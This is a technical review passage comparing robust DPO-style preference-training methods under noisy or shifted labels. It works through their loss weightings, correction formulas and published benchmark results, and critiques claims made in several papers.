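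*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) comes closer to measuring error. It compares language models' preferences between grammar corrections with the consensus of human annotators. The consensus contradicted 23% of the labels where three models agreed and 42% where they split two to one. These percentages come from only 31 and 19 pairs, because the annotators reached no consensus on the other 50.

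Estimates of the share of wrong preferences in a whole dataset vary widely. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate about 25% for Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of dialogues with an AI assistant. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 39% for the same collection and 48% for another, SHP, which would make SHP's labels only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

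The 25% estimate assumes that a trained model assigns wrong labels a low probability. In a test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, the same method and setting gave an estimate of only 24%, although it was almost exact on a different set of dialogues. Part of the estimated error comes from ambiguous pairs. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the suspicious pairs in Anthropic HH, they often found a prompt that a model should refuse and two answers that both complied.

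### Two KL methods with opposite weights

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed Dr. DPO to withstand flipped pairs. They write h = ln p for the log-likelihood of a pair, so h = −ℓ, and minimise

−β′ ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(hᵢ/β′) ]

Differentiating with respect to hᵢ gives pair i a weight proportional to exp(hᵢ/β′) = exp(−ℓᵢ/β′), so pairs with higher loss get less weight. Dr. DPO is the favourable KL objective with λ fixed at β′.

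On the full dataset with the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO is therefore equivalent to minimising mean absolute error, a symmetric loss whose expected ranking of models does not change when preference labels are randomly flipped. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses symmetric losses for preference training for the same reason.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, had a different problem in mind: users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their KL version, KLDPO, gives pair i a weight proportional to

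exp((ℓᵢ − average loss)/τ)

Subtracting the average loss from each ℓᵢ multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). High-loss pairs gain weight, as they do under the worst-case distribution Q satisfying KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r.

Dr. DPO and KLDPO use opposite signs, so if the ten training losses belonged to preference pairs, the mislabeled pair would have a weight of 0.017 in Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 and 0.41 in KLDPO with τ = 1.

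The reversal arises because the two methods maximise different quantities over the ball. Xu and colleagues maximise the loss, whereas Wu and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood. Maximising the log-likelihood minimises the loss, yet Wu and colleagues call the result a worst case. In their example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO moves almost all the weight to the first pair, which lowers the average loss from 0.55 to 0.10. Their upper-bound theorem has the same problem. Its proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, and hence the loss from below, so Dr. DPO has no certificate.

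The later paper *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) overlooks this difference when it describes the method of Xu and colleagues as an extension of the approach behind Dr. DPO.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If marks flip at random with a known probability η, one can correct the loss itself. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose rDPO, which replaces the loss on each pair with

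[ (1 − η) × (loss with the recorded mark) − η × (loss with the reversed mark) ] / (1 − 2η)

Let a be the loss with the correct mark and b the loss with the wrong one. Averaging over the random flip gives

(1 − η) · [(1 − η)a − ηb]/(1 − 2η) + η · [(1 − η)b − ηa]/(1 − 2η) = a

The terms in b cancel, so the expected value is the clean loss. If the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 and η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the mark is right and 3.03 when it is wrong. Their expected value is 0.105, the clean loss, but they are further apart than the original losses.

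Removing the bias thus increases the variance. For a simple class of models with a fixed number of parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2η). When 40% of the labels are flipped (η = 0.4), this factor is 5, and offsetting it takes 25 times as many pairs, the same multiple that Diochnos found for ERM with the 0–1 loss.

The method is also risky for flexible models. Reversing a recorded preference raises its loss by the margin m, so the corrected loss equals ℓ − ηm/(1 − 2η). A network that can fit every recorded preference can lower this loss without limit by enlarging all the margins, including those of mislabeled pairs. The theory rules this out by bounding the parameters.

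An earlier variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses ℓ + ηm instead. This applies label smoothing to preferences, which discourages confidence but does not remove the bias.

The table compares these methods on a batch of two pairs. The model assigns probability p = 0.9 to the labelled preference in one pair and p = 0.1 in the other. The push is how strongly the gradient raises a pair's margin, with weights scaled to average 1. The last column gives the preference probability for answer A that an unrestricted model learns from a single comparison judged by many annotators, 80% of whom favour A.

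| Method | Push when p = 0.9 | Push when p = 0.1 | Learned probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.67 |
| cDPO, η = 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| rDPO, η = 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1 |

If the dissenting 20% made mistakes, the right probability is 1, which both Dr. DPO and rDPO give. If they have different tastes, the right probability is 0.80, but both methods still give 1 and so ignore the minority's preference. KLDPO shifts the probability towards the minority's preference, which makes sense if that group may be larger among future users.

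### Tests with flipped preferences

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on the Anthropic HH dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to 40% of the pairs, selected at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the trained model's preference matches the recorded one. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the dataset's chosen one.

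| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO was 2.6 to 4.1 points more accurate than DPO at every flip rate. It was more accurate even without added flips, which is consistent with the evidence that the original labels are already noisy. The test labels are noisy too, which makes the measured differences smaller than the true ones. If a random 25% of the test labels were wrong, measured accuracies of 63.6% and 66.2% would correspond to true accuracies of about 77% and 82%.

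The win rates are harder to interpret. With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell by 7 points but its win rate rose by 5. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so chance probably accounts for part of Dr. DPO's 13-point lead over DPO in win rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues found a smaller lead for Dr. DPO over DPO. They trained two larger models, Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B, on multilingual conversations with 40% of the preferences flipped. Dr. DPO's win rates were 60.6% and 62.0%, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO. rDPO did slightly worse than DPO on both models, at 57.4% and 59.9%.

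Their own method, Hölder-DPO, reached 63.1% and 64.7%. It multiplies each pair's gradient by a power of p, so a pair that the model strongly contradicts has almost no influence. They argue that no earlier method, including Dr. DPO, has this property. That is hard to reconcile with Dr. DPO's published gradient, in which a pair's weight is proportional to p^(1/β′) and so also vanishes as p approaches zero. Hölder-DPO can also clean a dataset. After they removed the pairs it flagged in Anthropic HH, DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the remaining pairs both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full data.

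Kim and colleagues take the worst case over the label alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the share of annotators who would prefer the first answer. It places a chi-squared ball of radius ρ around q, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

√(ρq(1 − q)) × |m|

The formula holds as long as the worst-case probability stays between 0 and 1. The penalty discourages confidence most when opinion is evenly divided. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.03, the model learns a probability of 0.73. If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. DPO-PRO then protects against wrong labels only if the labels are smoothed first.

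DPO-PRO was tested with Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The table gives win rates computed with a reward model.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

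Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the other two methods at all noise levels on this measure, but it scored below both when 30% of the preferences were flipped. Its clearest advantage under noise came at 60%, where most of the recorded preferences are wrong and a model benefits from learning less from them. Dr. DPO had the lowest score at that level. Its weights would suggest this result, because they reduce the influence of pairs that contradict the majority, and at 60% those pairs are the correct ones.

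Several newer methods try to identify wrong preference labels pair by pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair and can reverse the gradient when that probability exceeds one half. *PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes flipped pairs from uninformative ones, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lowers the weight of suspicious pairs. Both papers use UltraFeedback with artificially flipped labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns the weights and also tests them on random swaps.

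However, randomly flipped labels are the easiest case. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong. For instance, if annotators consistently favour long answers over accurate ones, a model can learn the same preference. The wrong labels then have low losses, so Dr. DPO gives them more weight.

### Tests with shifted preferences

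Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO on changes in what users want. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the training and evaluation preferences matched but got worse as they diverged, while KLDPO stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO beat DPO on all five.

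They also trained three Llama models on general preferences and tested them on standard benchmarks. KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions, with 0.56 against 0.48 at one billion parameters, 0.74 against 0.55 at three billion and 0.75 against 0.62 at eight billion. On the largest model, KLDPO also scored higher in mathematics (0.22 against 0.03) but lower in multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). The comparison does not include scores from before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the models or only done less damage than DPO.

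The main experiments included no flipped labels. For the benchmark tests, a reward model scored ten answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Every label therefore agreed with the reward model, so it was safe to give high-loss pairs more weight. With real annotation errors, the small τ values used in these tests (0.005 to 0.1) could be harmful. At τ = 0.1, the mislabelled pair among the ten training losses would get almost all the weight. Nobody appears to have compared KLDPO and Dr. DPO on the same flipped data.

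*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total-variation ball of radius α within each minibatch to prepare for new kinds of prompts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović trained reward models based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at α = 0.2, 61.0% at α = 0.4 and 46.4% at α = 1. The gain at α = 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors.

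DPO improved even at radii large enough to ruin a reward model. At α = 1, where all the weight goes to the hardest pair in each batch, its score on test pairs from the training dataset rose from 60.9 to 64.5. On a separate set of conversations, the best score was 64.4 at α = 0.4, compared with 61.1 for ordinary DPO. Mandal and colleagues did not flip any labels, so the results do not show whether emphasizing hard pairs still helps when some labels are wrong.

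*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) extends robust training with KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein balls to settings where the model keeps generating new answers. It allows for noisy reward differences if the noise averages to zero, a condition that flipped binary labels do not meet. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test KL, total-variation or chi-squared robustness in preference training on deliberately small samples, although sampling error is the main theoretical reason for using a KL ball.

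### The KL penalty on the model

KL divergence has a second use in preference training that is easy to confuse with a KL ball around the data. RLHF maximises

E[reward] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. It compares two distributions over answers to the same prompt, whereas KL(Q‖P̂) compares two distributions over training examples. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters DPO through the reference model. Ordinary DPO therefore includes the penalty but no ball around the data, while KLDPO includes both.

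The best model under the penalty gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(reward/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A's estimated reward is higher by 1. The trained model then gives A with a probability of 73% if β = 1 and 99.995% if β = 0.1. If wrong labels had made B's estimated reward higher by 1, the same probabilities would apply to B. A larger β limits the damage from wrong labels but limits learning from correct ones just as much.

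Wu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the penalty as distributional robustness. They rewrite it as a KL ball of radius η′ around the reference model and relate the two by

β = √(Var(reward)/(2η′))

where the variance is over the reference model's answers. A smaller β corresponds to a larger ball, which they say protects against low-quality answers in the data behind the reference model. But training picks the model with the highest reward in this ball, so the ball contains the options open to the trainer and no adversary. Their experiment fits this simpler reading. When they had first trained the reference model on low-quality film reviews, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1, presumably because the model had to move further from a bad start.

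The KL penalty and an ambiguity set can be used together or separately. Mandal and colleagues keep the penalty in the objective and optimize for the worst case over a total-variation ball of prompt distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places an ambiguity set around the rewards and removes the penalty from the objective. It uses KL divergence only to measure how far the model has drifted.
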